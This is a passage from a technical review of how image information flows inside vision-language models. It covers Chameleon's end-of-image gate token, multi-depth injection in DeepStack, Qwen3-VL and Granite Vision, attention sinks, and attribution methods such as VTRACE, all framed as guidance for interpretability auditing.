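If the information does go through one token, there are far fewer connections to check. With 1,024 image tokens, a 20-token question and 32 layers, the text has 655,360 connections to the image per head but only 640 to the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues point out that this makes it easier to trace how the image affects the text, to steer how the model interprets an image and to fine-tune the model. The software could also discard the image tokens early to save memory, since the end-of-image token summarizes them.

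Chameleon-7B's caption scores fall when the image tokens are unavailable, so some image information appears to bypass the gate token. Monitoring that token would be a reasonable way to check which animal the model has recognized, but guaranteeing that no image information reaches the answer would require blocking the image tokens as well as the gate.

The researchers name two risks. The first is that a single token has less capacity than a thousand, which could limit reasoning about detailed pictures. Normal scores hardly changed when fine-tuning opened other paths, so there is no sign that the gate limited the models on these tasks, although the training run may have been too short to reveal a benefit. The second risk is that a small change to that token could alter the whole answer, which might help an attacker. The patching results make this risk credible, but the researchers inserted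 the new state by hand. An attacker who controls only the picture would have to find pixels that produce such a state, and the study doesn't test that.

### Three possible causes

Serra and colleagues propose that three factors together produce the narrow gate: the model learns to generate images, its developers train it from scratch on both images and text, and its image tokens encode low-level visual detail. Chameleon and Emu3 use tokenizers that encode local features of the picture. The other models use a vision encoder, whose features already reflect what the picture shows.

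| Model | Generates images | Trained from scratch on both | Low-level image tokens | Depends on the end-of-image token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | yes | yes | yes | strongly |
| Emu3 | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Janus | yes | no | no | no |
| VILA-U | yes | no | no | no |
| LLaVA-OneVision | no | no | no | no |
| Pixtral | no | no | no | no |

Janus and VILA-U generate images without a narrow gate, so image generation alone is not enough to produce one. VILA-U is the better counterexample because Janus uses separate pathways for understanding and generating images.

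In the table, training from scratch and low-level tokens always occur together, so either one could be responsible, or both could be necessary. The table also doesn't show whether generating images contributes, because both models trained from scratch do it. Three yes-or-no factors have eight combinations, and the six models cover only three of them. Separating the factors would require testing other combinations, such as a model trained from scratch that reads low-level tokens but doesn't generate images, or a pretrained language model that is given low-level tokens.

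The causes may also interact. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that the choice of tokenizer affects how well a model learns text, and that this effect comes through training the model to predict image tokens. Changing the tokenizer in a model that generates images would therefore also change what the model learns from predicting image tokens.

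After masked fine-tuning, Chameleon no longer needed the end-of-image token, though its tokenizer and origin were unchanged. Those two factors can therefore at most make a narrow gate likely.

### What about newer models?

Serra and colleagues did not study early-fusion models with continuous image tokens, and they examined only the direction from image to text. For text to image, *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) found that the image generators of six models could draw concepts directly from the states of text tokens. Those states therefore contain information that the generators can use, but the experiment doesn't show whether that information normally passes through one position.

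Developers still build models with discrete image tokens. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) lists LongCat-Next and UniAR as successors to Chameleon and Emu3. Many other models combine early joint training with a vision encoder, and *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) gives Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as examples. A knockout on one of these models could help separate the effects of joint training from those of low-level tokens.

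*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on continuous tokens. Its models were trained on text and raw image patches together, with the loss computed only on text, so they take in low-level visual input but never generate images. In the 8B model, the share of attention going to image tokens at layer 12 rose from 0.217 to 0.645 during a short stretch of training in which the loss fell sharply. The encoder-based model's share was similarly high. This might mean that visual information reaches the text directly from many image tokens. But Chameleon's last image token receives a lot of attention without holding anything useful, so only a knockout could establish this. Chen and colleagues also let the patches of an image attend to each other in both directions. Any image token can then summarize the whole picture, which removes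 one advantage of the end-of-image token.

A useful first check on a model of this kind is whether there is image information to trace. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, trained small models on patches and text and measured how much the loss rose when they replaced the picture with a uniform grey one. On scanned documents, the loss of a model with 323 million parameters fell by 0.83 during training, from 2.35 to 1.52, but replacing the picture never raised it by more than 0.11. Almost all the improvement came from learning the language of the documents. Blocking any token in that model would have had little effect because the model made so little use of the image.

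Ge and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 12B by shuffling the patches within each document image, which destroys the order of the letters but keeps the patches themselves. Gemma's loss rose by 0.53 to 0.76, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with an encoder. Its predictions thus depend on how the page is arranged, but the test doesn't show what route that information takes through the model. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 4 12B and another model without an encoder, Inkling-Small, were just as accurate when the early layers processed each kind of input separately. The exchange that matters for accuracy must therefore happen in later layers, though it could go through one token or many.

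Experiments that discard image tokens can't decide between these possibilities either. *PACE* (2026) removed about three quarters of the image tokens after the early layers of several models without an encoder. One of them, SAIL-7B, dropped only from 70.1 to 68.3 on a general benchmark, while Qwen3-VL dropped from 78.4 to 69.1. SAIL-7B's small drop is what we would expect if another token had already collected the information, but also if neighbouring patches repeat each other. The paper's own model started from a pretrained language model, so it isn't an early-fusion design.

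A direct follow-up would repeat the two knockouts and the patching on Gemma 4 12B or on models like Chen and colleagues'. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, a June 2026 paper whose authors include three members of the Narrow Gate group, still lists as future work a comparison with models trained on images and text from the start.

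## What happens when images enter at several depths?

With multi-depth injection, the same image enters the language model at the input and again at deeper layers, and each entry point may carry different information. An auditor therefore has more places to check and must find out which of them matter.

*DeepStack* (2024) introduced the method to give a model more visual detail without a longer sequence. Suppose the picture shows a red bus. The software shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder and projector turn it into 576 image tokens, which enter the sequence as they do in LLaVA. The software also processes a version of 672 by 672 pixels, which yields 2,304 tokens. Instead of lengthening the sequence with these, it sorts them into four groups of 576, so that each original token has a close neighbour from the same part of the picture in every group. It then adds one group to the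 states at the image positions after each of the first four layers:

$$H_i = P_i(H_{i-1}) + S_i, \qquad H_0 = X$$

Here *X* stands for the original image tokens, $P_i$ for layer *i*, $S_i$ for the group added after it, and $H_i$ for the resulting states at the image positions. The position covering the windscreen receives one coarse vector at the input and four finer ones soon afterwards.

The improvement comes from the extra detail. When the developers added the original tokens again at each layer, the average score on seven benchmarks stayed at 49.1, the same as without injection. When they added the finer tokens instead, it rose to 51.1.

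According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model's developers took features from three levels of the vision encoder, passed each set through its own projector, and added the results to the states in the first three layers of the language model. These additions contain no extra pixels. The developers wanted to preserve simple visual features as well as the more abstract ones that the encoder computes last.

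Granite Vision 4.1, a small IBM model for extracting data from documents, feeds image features into its language model at eight points. According to IBM's *granite vision 4.1 4b*, four of these entries carry features from different encoder depths, with the deepest features entering first. The other four carry the deepest features again, split into spatial groups to provide fine detail. But *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) points out that these four use the same features and grid as the first entry, so they add no resolution, though they might preserve details that the compression at the input loses.

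| Model | Main entry (at the input) | Later entries | Where the later features join |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | one small view of the picture | four groups from a larger version | after the first four layers |
| Qwen3-VL | final encoder features | features from three earlier encoder layers | after the first three layers |
| Granite Vision 4.1 | final encoder features | features from three earlier encoder layers, then four more versions of the final ones | layers 3, 6 and 9, then 12, 15, 18 and 21 (counting from 0) |

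All these additions go to the image positions, so blocking every other token from attending to those positions still cuts off every entry. But replacing only the image tokens before the first layer of Qwen3-VL doesn't remove the original image, because the later entries still supply information from it. A state at layer 10 blends all the entries, so patching it can't show which of them supplied the colour of the bus. The patching results on Qwen3-VL's direct and text-mediated routes have the same limit.

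### Showing each entry a different picture

Descriptions of these designs tend to infer an entry point's function from its depth. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* describes Qwen3-VL's visual features as "repeatedly reinforced" at several depths, and IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* names the injection scheme as one of two main reasons for Granite's performance. Benchmark scores can't show what each entry point contributes, because all of them normally receive the same picture and the visual information behind a correct answer could have come through any of them.

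Du and colleagues therefore gave the entries different versions of one picture. They took 64 photographs, each with two objects that they could recolour separately, which gave 128 pairs of a red and a blue version. They then changed the features at one entry, only on the tokens that overlapped the object:

$$v = v_{\text{red}} + k\,(v_{\text{blue}} - v_{\text{red}})$$

The researchers edited either the main entry or all the later entries together, and the rest kept the original photograph throughout. The edit supplied the red bus at *k* = 0 and the blue one at *k* = 1, so if the answer switched from "red" to "blue", the edit must have caused it. As a control, the researchers also asked about the photograph's other object.

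| Model | Answers changed by the main entry | Answers changed by the later entries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81 of 124 (65%) | 0 of 124 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93 of 126 (74%) | 0 of 126 |
| Granite Vision 4.1 | 24 of 128 (19%) | 34 of 128 (27%) |
| DeepStack | 6 of 128 (5%) | 80 of 128 (63%) |

DeepStack's answers follow its later entries, the two Qwen models' answers follow the main entry, and Granite's lean slightly towards the later ones. At most four control answers changed in any test, so the edits did not simply push the model towards saying "blue".

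Some answers could not change. If the bus was blue in the original photograph, a model that follows the main entry answers "blue" whatever the later entries show. Counting only answers that started as "red" gives the same pattern. The later entries changed none of 54 such answers in Qwen3-VL-8B and 80 of 107 in DeepStack.

DeepStack's later entries also carry four times as many tokens as its main entry, so its answers might follow them just because the change there is larger. To test this, the researchers adjusted *k* until the changes at both entries were the same size relative to the states that received them. DeepStack's answers still followed the later entries, and those of the 8B and 32B Qwen models still followed the main entry. Granite's results were less consistent. Of 15 comparisons of its answer probabilities, with different answer formats and edit strengths, nine favoured the later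 entries, three favoured the main entry and three clearly favoured neither.

The full test covered nine models. All five sizes of Qwen3-VL followed the main entry, as did Cosmos3-Nano and Cosmos3-Super, which Nvidia developed from Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B. These seven models share a design and much of their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. The study can't show why the three designs behaved differently, because their encoder features, projectors, injection depth and training all vary at once. The only color change in its photographs was from red to blue.

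### Four roles an entry can have

Du and colleagues distinguish four properties of an entry point: whether it determines the answer when the entry points disagree, whether it gains influence when another entry point receives a poor image, whether it repairs the errors that a poor image causes, and whether a developer can remove it without much loss.

A toy model shows why these can come apart. Let *m* be +1 if the main entry shows a blue bus and −1 if it shows a red one, and let *l* do the same for the later entry. The model answers "blue" whenever

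$$m + 3l > 0$$

If the entries disagree, the later one always determines the model's answer. But if a developer removes the later entry by setting *l* to zero, the model still gets every ordinary picture right, because *m* alone has the correct sign.

DeepStack behaves much like this on questions about object attributes. Du and colleagues asked 1,838 such questions about 1,000 new photographs (999 for Granite) and set the features of one or both entries to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

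| Entries that receive the picture | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Granite Vision 4.1 | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main and later | 72.50 | 72.75 | 73.27 | 79.50 |
| Main only | 72.20 | 71.90 | 51.60 | 77.85 |
| Later only | 54.45 | 67.60 | 11.66 | 76.05 |
| Neither | 31.55 | 43.20 | 1.00 | 11.45 |

DeepStack can use an image from either its main entry or its later entries alone, although its answer followed the later ones in most cases where the two conflicted. When one machine encodes the image and another runs the language model, the first can therefore send only the main entry. This took 49% fewer bytes than sending all entries in more heavily compressed form, with about the same accuracy.

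How much accuracy drops depends on what replaces the missing features. Filling Granite's main entry with its average over 48 other pictures instead of zeros raised accuracy from 11.66% to 69.77%. The same change in DeepStack lowered accuracy from 76.05% to 29.35%. Averages are therefore not always safer than zeros, and a large loss can come from the unfamiliar replacement rather than from missing information.

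The effect also depends on the task. In exploratory runs, removing DeepStack's later entries lowered scores by 1.65 points on these attribute questions, 3.91 on spatial questions and 9.48 on a benchmark of scanned documents, where fine detail matters more.

#### More influence after a slight blur

In the toy model, switching *l* from red to blue raises the score by 6, whatever the main entry shows. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the effect of the later entries depends on what the main entry shows. Du and colleagues showed this model simple shapes with vertical or horizontal stripes and gave the later entries the wrong stripe direction. The same later features switched 20% of the answers when the picture at the main entry was clear and 81% when it was slightly blurred.

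Without a conflict, blurring the pictures left accuracy at 100% and lowered the log odds of the correct answer only from 19.6 to 18.5. But the average effect of the later features on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities rose from 8.8 to 27.6. Blurring therefore increased the later features' own effect as well as weakening the main entry's. An audit that used only clear pictures would have missed this increase.

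Poor image quality increases the later entries' influence in some tests but not others. Their influence increased for colour in synthetic scenes in all four models in the table. But it fell for Qwen3-VL-8B at the strongest stripe blur, and lowering the contrast of photographs hardly changed how often the later entries switched Qwen3-VL-32B's answers. The researchers caution that a larger effect is not evidence that the model detects the poor quality.

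#### Repairing errors

To test repair, the researchers removed the conflict. Both entries showed the same scene, but each could receive a clear or a degraded version. If *A* is accuracy, the repair by the later entries is

$$G = A(\text{main degraded, later clear}) - A(\text{both degraded})$$

Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B each lost 50 percentage points when both entries were degraded with the strongest stripe blur. Giving the later entries the clear picture recovered 48 of those points in the 32B model but only 8 in the 8B model, where the 95% interval runs from −6 to 22 and so includes zero. Both models have the same arrangement of entries and follow the main entry in a conflict about colour, so neither property predicts this difference.

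The repair doesn't work on every task either. When the 32B model read short pieces of text and chose a numbered option, degrading both entries again lowered its score by 50 points, and clear later features recovered none of them. On scanned documents, they recovered at most 0.03 in either model, out of losses of 0.52 and 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Du and colleagues note that Qwen3-VL's developers had reported gains on documents from adding the later entries. The two results are compatible, because training a model with extra entries is a different experiment from changing what those entries receive in a trained model.

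The repair results still helped predict which entries a model could lose. Before scoring the new photographs, the researchers used these results to predict which single entry would be enough for each model, and five of the six predictions they tested with zeros were correct. A reader relying on the conflict test alone would have wrongly concluded that DeepStack needs its later entries for attribute questions.

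### From a wiring diagram to an audit point

The wiring diagram of a multi-depth model shows the possible audit points but not which ones matter most. That depends on the trained model, the task, the picture quality and which of the four roles the auditor cares about. For colour answers on clear photographs, good places to start are the main entry in Qwen3-VL-32B and the later entries in DeepStack. For stripes in a slightly blurred picture, the later entries in Qwen3-VL-32B need checking too.

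Models of one design may still share some properties. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) finds a bottleneck for reading text at layer 17 in both the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, and attributes its location to the injection scheme. But the two models also share a training method and a family of language models, which could equally explain the match. A shared bottleneck deeper in the network would also not show which entry point had supplied the text.

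### Where image and text states meet

Another approach is to look at the states that form after the image has entered. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the image enters once, with Qwen3-VL-8B. They ran both models on captioned photographs and collected states from image and text positions at three layers. At each layer they sorted the states into 8,192 neighbourhoods, using a statistical model that describes a state *x* in neighbourhood *k* as

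$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the neighbourhood's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions in which its members vary, *z* holds the state's coordinates along those directions, and ε is noise. They called a neighbourhood mixed if neither image states nor text states made up at least 80% of it. One such neighbourhood in Qwen3-VL contained patches showing polar bears and words from captions about them.

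| Model | Mixed, early layer | Mixed, middle layer | Mixed, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

Image and text states mix gradually in LLaVA, mostly in the later layers. In Qwen3-VL they mix early, partly separate, and then recombine to some extent near the output. This pattern held when the researchers raised or lowered the 80% threshold. Even at the peaks, however, fewer than 6% of neighbourhoods were mixed.

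Kachko and colleagues consider Qwen3-VL's early mixing consistent with its early injection of image features. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their language model, vision encoder and training data. A more direct test would be to set the image features that enter Qwen3-VL-8B after the first entry point to zero and repeat the analysis. If the early mixing remained, injection at inference could not be causing it, although training with injection still might have.

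Comparing the geometry of image and text states can show that they are similar at some layer and that this layer differs between models, but it can't show that information has moved between them or that an answer depends on that information. In Chameleon, image and text states stay almost entirely separate, yet image information reaches the answer through the end-of-image token.

To test for influence on the output, Kachko and colleagues moved states part of the way towards a neighbourhood's centre:

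$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$$

They then rated, from 0 to 2, how well the model wrote fluently about that neighbourhood's concept. They tried 15 values of α and kept the best for each concept, so the scores show how far such a change can steer the model, not what the states do in a normal run.

At layer 8 of LLaVA, where no neighbourhood was mixed, moving image states towards text-dominated neighbourhoods scored 1.244, nearly as high as the 1.307 for image-dominated ones. At layer 29, where mixing was most common, changing only the image states had little effect. The researchers suggest that the visual information had already passed into the language model's other states by then.

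## Does finding the image token show which part of the picture was used?

Finding the image tokens that control an answer may not show which part of the picture the model used. Researchers usually draw their results as a heat map over the picture, because every image token has a place in it. But the vision encoder moves information between patches before the language model receives the tokens, so in a picture of an orange on a tablecloth, a token from the tablecloth may hold the orange's colour.

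Suppose an encoder has one attention layer, in which the tablecloth patch gives 80% of its weight to itself and 20% to the orange patch. If the orange patch carries a 1 for blue and the tablecloth patch a 0, the tablecloth token leaves the encoder with a 0.2 for blue. Patching that token can then change the answer to a question about the orange, and the heat map will highlight the tablecloth. Real encoders have many layers, and Vo describes their output tokens as capturing both local detail and global structure.

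### Information outside the object

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, looked for such spread in five models with a vision encoder. In their simplest test, the model is given a picture of three coloured squares in a row on an empty background and has to name the colour of the square on one side of another. They trained a linear probe on the squares' tokens, taken straight from the projector, to predict whether a square came first, second or third. The probe also gave consistent predictions for tokens from the empty background, classifying whole strips of them in line with a square as "first" or "third".

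The researchers then replaced image tokens with tokens from a second picture, whose colours they had arranged so that the swap changed only the information about left-right order. Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. When they also swapped the tokens for the background strips, the model named the colour on the wrong side. An auditor who swapped only the squares' tokens would have missed much of the evidence about their order.

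This information may not all have come from the squares. A background token can encode its own position in the picture, and Cui and colleagues found that the encoder represents both absolute and relative position. The language model can also compute the order itself. After the researchers removed the order from the encoder's output, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and patching the squares' tokens alone now switched the answer in layers 11–20.

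For naming an object, its own tokens matter far more. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) replaced chosen image tokens with an average token at the language model's input, then asked the model to list the objects in the picture or to draw a box around one of them. They scored boxes by *intersection over union*, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Each cell gives the localization score and the percentage of objects named.

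| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 / 58.1 | 47.0 / 65.3 | 72.6 / 83.3 |
| The object's tokens | 5.9 / 19.4 | 7.4 / 31.4 | 11.3 / 33.2 |
| The object's tokens and a margin of two | 0.3 / 10.6 | 0.3 / 12.5 | 2.0 / 20.7 |
| A similar number at random | 35.1 / 56.6 | 45.3 / 63.9 | 70.5 / 83.0 |
| A similar number, chosen by integrated gradients | 15.8 / 44.0 | 13.1 / 49.2 | 16.2 / 71.0 |
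| Tokens with unusually long vectors | 35.1 / 59.5 | 46.5 / 65.0 | 72.6 / 83.4 |

Most of the evidence evidently sits in the tokens at the object's position. Yet the models still named 19–33% of the objects after the researchers replaced those tokens, and fewer when they replaced the surrounding tokens too. Guessing from the scene probably doesn't explain all of these successes, because the researchers kept only objects that the models failed to identify once an image editor had painted them out. Neighbouring tokens probably held some information about the object. Some successes may also be luck, since the prompt asked for a list.

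When all the image tokens were shuffled, LLaVA-1.5-7B named 62.4% of the objects, slightly more than normal, but its localization score fell to 1.9. Naming apparently depends on the content of the tokens and hardly at all on their position in the sequence.

### Causal tracing inside the encoder

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied activation patching to the encoder itself. They started with CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They ran the encoder on the picture and on a noisy copy, then restored one token's clean state at one layer of the noisy run. A token's causal effect is its restoration score, here the share of the lost match score that this recovers.

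They compared this effect with the intersection over union of the token's patch and a box around the object. Over 100 samples, the correlation between the two was 0.062, and it stayed low at every layer. It would have been high if the most influential tokens had been the ones on the object. Six larger models gave similar results, both with blur and with the kind of noise that diffusion image generators learn to remove.

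| Model | Correlation with noise | Correlation with blur | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 10 |
| InternVL-2 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 6 |
| SmolVLM | 0.001 | −0.002 | 1 |

Some image tokens were influential. In Qwen-2.5, restoring the best single token from a blurred picture recovered 80% of the score on average. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can have a causal effect without lying on the object, but they call the evidence from the larger models preliminary.

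Their measure of overlap weakens the conclusion. Their example of the mismatch is a CLIP token with an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of only 0.049. But if the object's box covers 20 patches, a patch that lies wholly on the object has an overlap of only 1/20, or 0.05, so the token in their example may be in the middle of the target. Dividing the shared area by the area of the patch would fix this. Other influential tokens had no overlap at all, which is better evidence of a mismatch.

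The low correlations are compatible with the large effect of replacing an object's tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced all of the object's tokens at once, whereas Kumar S and colleagues restored one token at a time. When many tokens hold the same information, restoring any one of them may add little.

Even a better measure would not show whether the encoder moved information about the lady to an influential background token or the model is using the background itself. Changing the pixels would distinguish these explanations. If painting over the lady changes the state at that token and painting over the background patch does not, the token's content came from the lady.

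### Attention sinks among the image tokens

Some image tokens attract heavy attention whatever the text is about. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B the words "knife" and "cup" both drew attention to the same irrelevant patches, most of them in the background. The states of these sinks had enormous values in entries 1415 and 2533. The marker at the start of every text, a well-known sink in language models, has its largest values in the same two entries. Kang and colleagues therefore identify a sink by

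$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}} \ge 20$$

where *D* is the length of the vector. If 4,095 entries have size 1 and entry 1415 has size 25, the root mean square is about 1.07 and φ is about 23, so the token counts as a sink. The entries to check depend on the language model.

Blocking the text from attending to these sinks hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it substantially. The sinks also added less to the text tokens' residual streams than other image tokens did. A bright patch on a heat map may therefore be one of the least informative parts of the image.

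The attention weight on sinks still seems to serve a purpose. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of it to other image tokens in heads that focus on the picture, which raised accuracy on an object hallucination test from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did this in every head, the model could no longer answer.

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan et al., 2025) distinguishes these sinks from others that LLaVA inherits from its vision encoder. For each picture, the encoder gives three to five tokens unusually long vectors. Inside the language model, these tokens have large values in entries 982, 2494 and 3263, so the test above can miss them. Each receives about 1.13% of the attention, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token.

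When Luo and colleagues translated the inherited sinks into words, those from pictures of cats tended to give "cat", even though a sink need not lie on the animal. When they ran models on the inherited sinks alone, the models did well on questions about the whole scene in simple pictures. The models answered questions about small details better without the sinks. The inherited sinks pose a different problem for an auditor than the empty ones, because they have useful content but misleading positions.

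*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the inherited sinks describe the picture. Across 1,000 pictures, each picture's average sink vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with every other picture's. Removing both kinds of sink changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score only from 52.7 to 52.8. The attention that had gone to the language model's own image sinks moved to sinks in the system prompt. Fan and colleagues class about 40% of image tokens as sinks or "dead" tokens, which are similar across pictures and attract little attention.

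Sink vectors with a similarity of 0.99 can still carry some information about the picture. Suppose each sink vector has a fixed part of length 10 and a part of length 1 that depends on the picture, with all these parts at right angles. Two such vectors have a similarity of 100/101, or 0.990, although their picture-dependent parts are unrelated. The removal test shows that the model can do without the sinks on average, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues' replacement of long-vector tokens also suggests this. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the sinks can be enough to answer some questions. These results would all be consistent with the sinks holding a rough summary of the picture that other tokens also hold.

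### Attention without information

Sinks can also mislead an auditor about the layer at which a model uses its input. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, which receives video and sound as tokens in its text sequence, in *From Senses to Decisions*. In the 3B version, the last token attends mostly to text until layer 31, where its attention to video jumps and stays high to the end. Judged by attention alone, the model seems to use the video just before it answers.

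The jump came from a few video tokens, usually the first in a frame. These tokens had the same oversized entries as the sinks in the system prompt. The researchers blocked attention to the video from layer 31 onwards and measured accuracy on four-option questions about who speaks, what they say and what happens.

| Blocked in layers 31–35 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.24% |
| Last token from video | 42.24% |
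| All text from video | 42.31% |
| All text from video and audio | 42.52% |

Suharitdamrong and colleagues conclude that no audio or visual information flows from those tokens through the late layers, but the test shows only that the model can do without such flow on average. The late layers can still contain audio-visual content, because earlier layers have already copied it into the text.

To find where that happens, the researchers blocked connections in windows of seven layers, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. Video and audio information entered the question's tokens in the middle layers and passed from there to the last token in the late layers. The model used mainly video for questions it could answer by sight, and both video and audio for questions about speech. Blocking the last token's direct access to video or audio had no comparable effect. This matches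 the text-mediated route in projection models. The questions here also listed their possible answers, which can favour that route.

Attention scores can be a poor guide to which part of the picture a model used, even apart from sinks. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, replaced learned scores in selected layers with random noise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on seven benchmarks changed by −0.4 to +1.2 points. The learned scores did contain some signal. Regions relevant to the question accounted for 13.1% of the strong links between patches when the model answered correctly and 4.2% when it was wrong. But this correlation across answers can't establish what any one answer relied on.

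### Attribution methods

Token attribution is meant to improve on raw attention maps by scoring each input token's contribution to the output, but the scores can still miss the evidence. Schaumlöffel and colleagues selected one set of tokens using integrated gradients, which adds up how strongly the output responds to a token as its vector moves from a neutral value to its actual one. Replacing those tokens did much less damage than replacing the tokens under the object.

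In September 2026, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, introduced VTRACE, a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. An image token may affect an early word, which then affects the answer. VTRACE first estimates the direct contribution of each token to each later one, using value vectors as well as attention weights, and averages it over the layers. With these estimates in a matrix *W*, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, the method adds up the paths of every length:

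$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

The sum ends because a token can contribute only to later tokens. If a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to the word "wearing", and "wearing" contributes 0.4 to the answer, the patch's total contribution is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the relevant patch, which shows an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution and 2nd after the method added all the paths.

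Nobody has labels for which tokens a model used, so the researchers tested *faithfulness* by changing the picture. They held the model's response fixed, blurred the regions of the highest-ranked tokens first, and ran the whole picture through the encoder again after each of up to 20 steps. If the ranking is faithful, the likelihood of the original response should fall quickly. The reverse test started from a fully blurred picture and restored the same regions in the same order, so the likelihood should rise quickly. Both scores are areas under a curve from 0 to 1, and a likelihood that changed in proportion to the number of regions would give 0.5.

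On six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE scored 0.557–0.684 for restoring regions, where higher is better. The best of seven other methods on each benchmark scored 0.531–0.644. For blurring, where lower is better, VTRACE scored 0.296–0.379 and the best other method scored 0.324–0.417. VTRACE also outperformed the other methods on Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-8B, and it did so for both right and wrong answers.

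This is fairly good evidence that token positions remain useful despite the mixing. The scores come from tokens inside the language model, but the test changes pixels, and the encoder can spread that change across tokens. If a token's position were unrelated to its content, the ranking would not predict the effect of blurring.

The evidence concerns average rankings and the likelihood of the entire response. A region could therefore score highly because it supports a descriptive remark in the reasoning, even if the final answer depends on something else. VTRACE can compute scores for the answer alone, but the main test used complete responses. The path sum also multiplies connection strengths without checking that the same information travels along the whole path. For example, the token "wearing" may receive information about the cap from the image patch but pass on only grammatical information.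 Because *W* averages over layers, the sum can also join a late-layer connection to an early-layer one that could not have used its result.

Heavy blurring is also a problem because the model may never have seen pictures blurred that way. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025), which presents another attribution method, therefore concentrates on small changes. It keeps the preceding text fixed and measures how the score of a single object word changes as the top-ranked regions are removed or restored. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know about one claim in an answer. The paper tests four models, including Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Neither study offers evidence about cross-attention or early-fusion designs.

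### Would removing the encoder help?

In a model without an encoder, such as Gemma 4 12B, each image token enters the language model carrying only the contents of its own patch. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much local detail these tokens keep. The researchers trained decoders to rebuild pictures of documents from the image tokens and then to read a five-character code on each page. They recovered 42 of 48 codes from Gemma 4 and 46 from Fuyu, another encoder-free model. They recovered none from Qwen3-VL, InternVL or LLaVA-1.5, although the decoders could usually tell where on the page the code was.

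Models with encoders can read documents, so despite the zeros, an encoder's tokens may contain readable text in a form that these decoders couldn't extract. Zhou and colleagues were studying privacy, and their experiment tested what the tokens contain, not which of them an answer depends on.

Having unmixed tokens at the input helps an audit only a little, because replacing one before the first layer amounts to editing that patch of the picture, which an auditor can do with any model. The benefit would be larger if tokens stayed local deeper in the network, where the model uses them, but there is some reason to doubt that they do. Without an encoder, the language model's own layers have to combine the patches, and Brown and colleagues saw image tokens in such a model change through layers 4 to 13. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes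 the same problem in models with encoders, where mixing inside the language model can leave a token without the content of its patch. It proposes to fix this with an extra training objective that ties each image token to words for what its patch shows. In Chameleon, much of the image information ends up in the end-of-image token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture.

No published study appears to have used causal tracing or token attribution to test whether encoder-free models make the evidence easier to locate. A good first test would swap only the tokens for Cui and colleagues' squares at successive layers of Gemma 4 12B. This would show how far into the network a token's position remains a reliable guide to its content.

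## Is visual information that is present inside the model also used?

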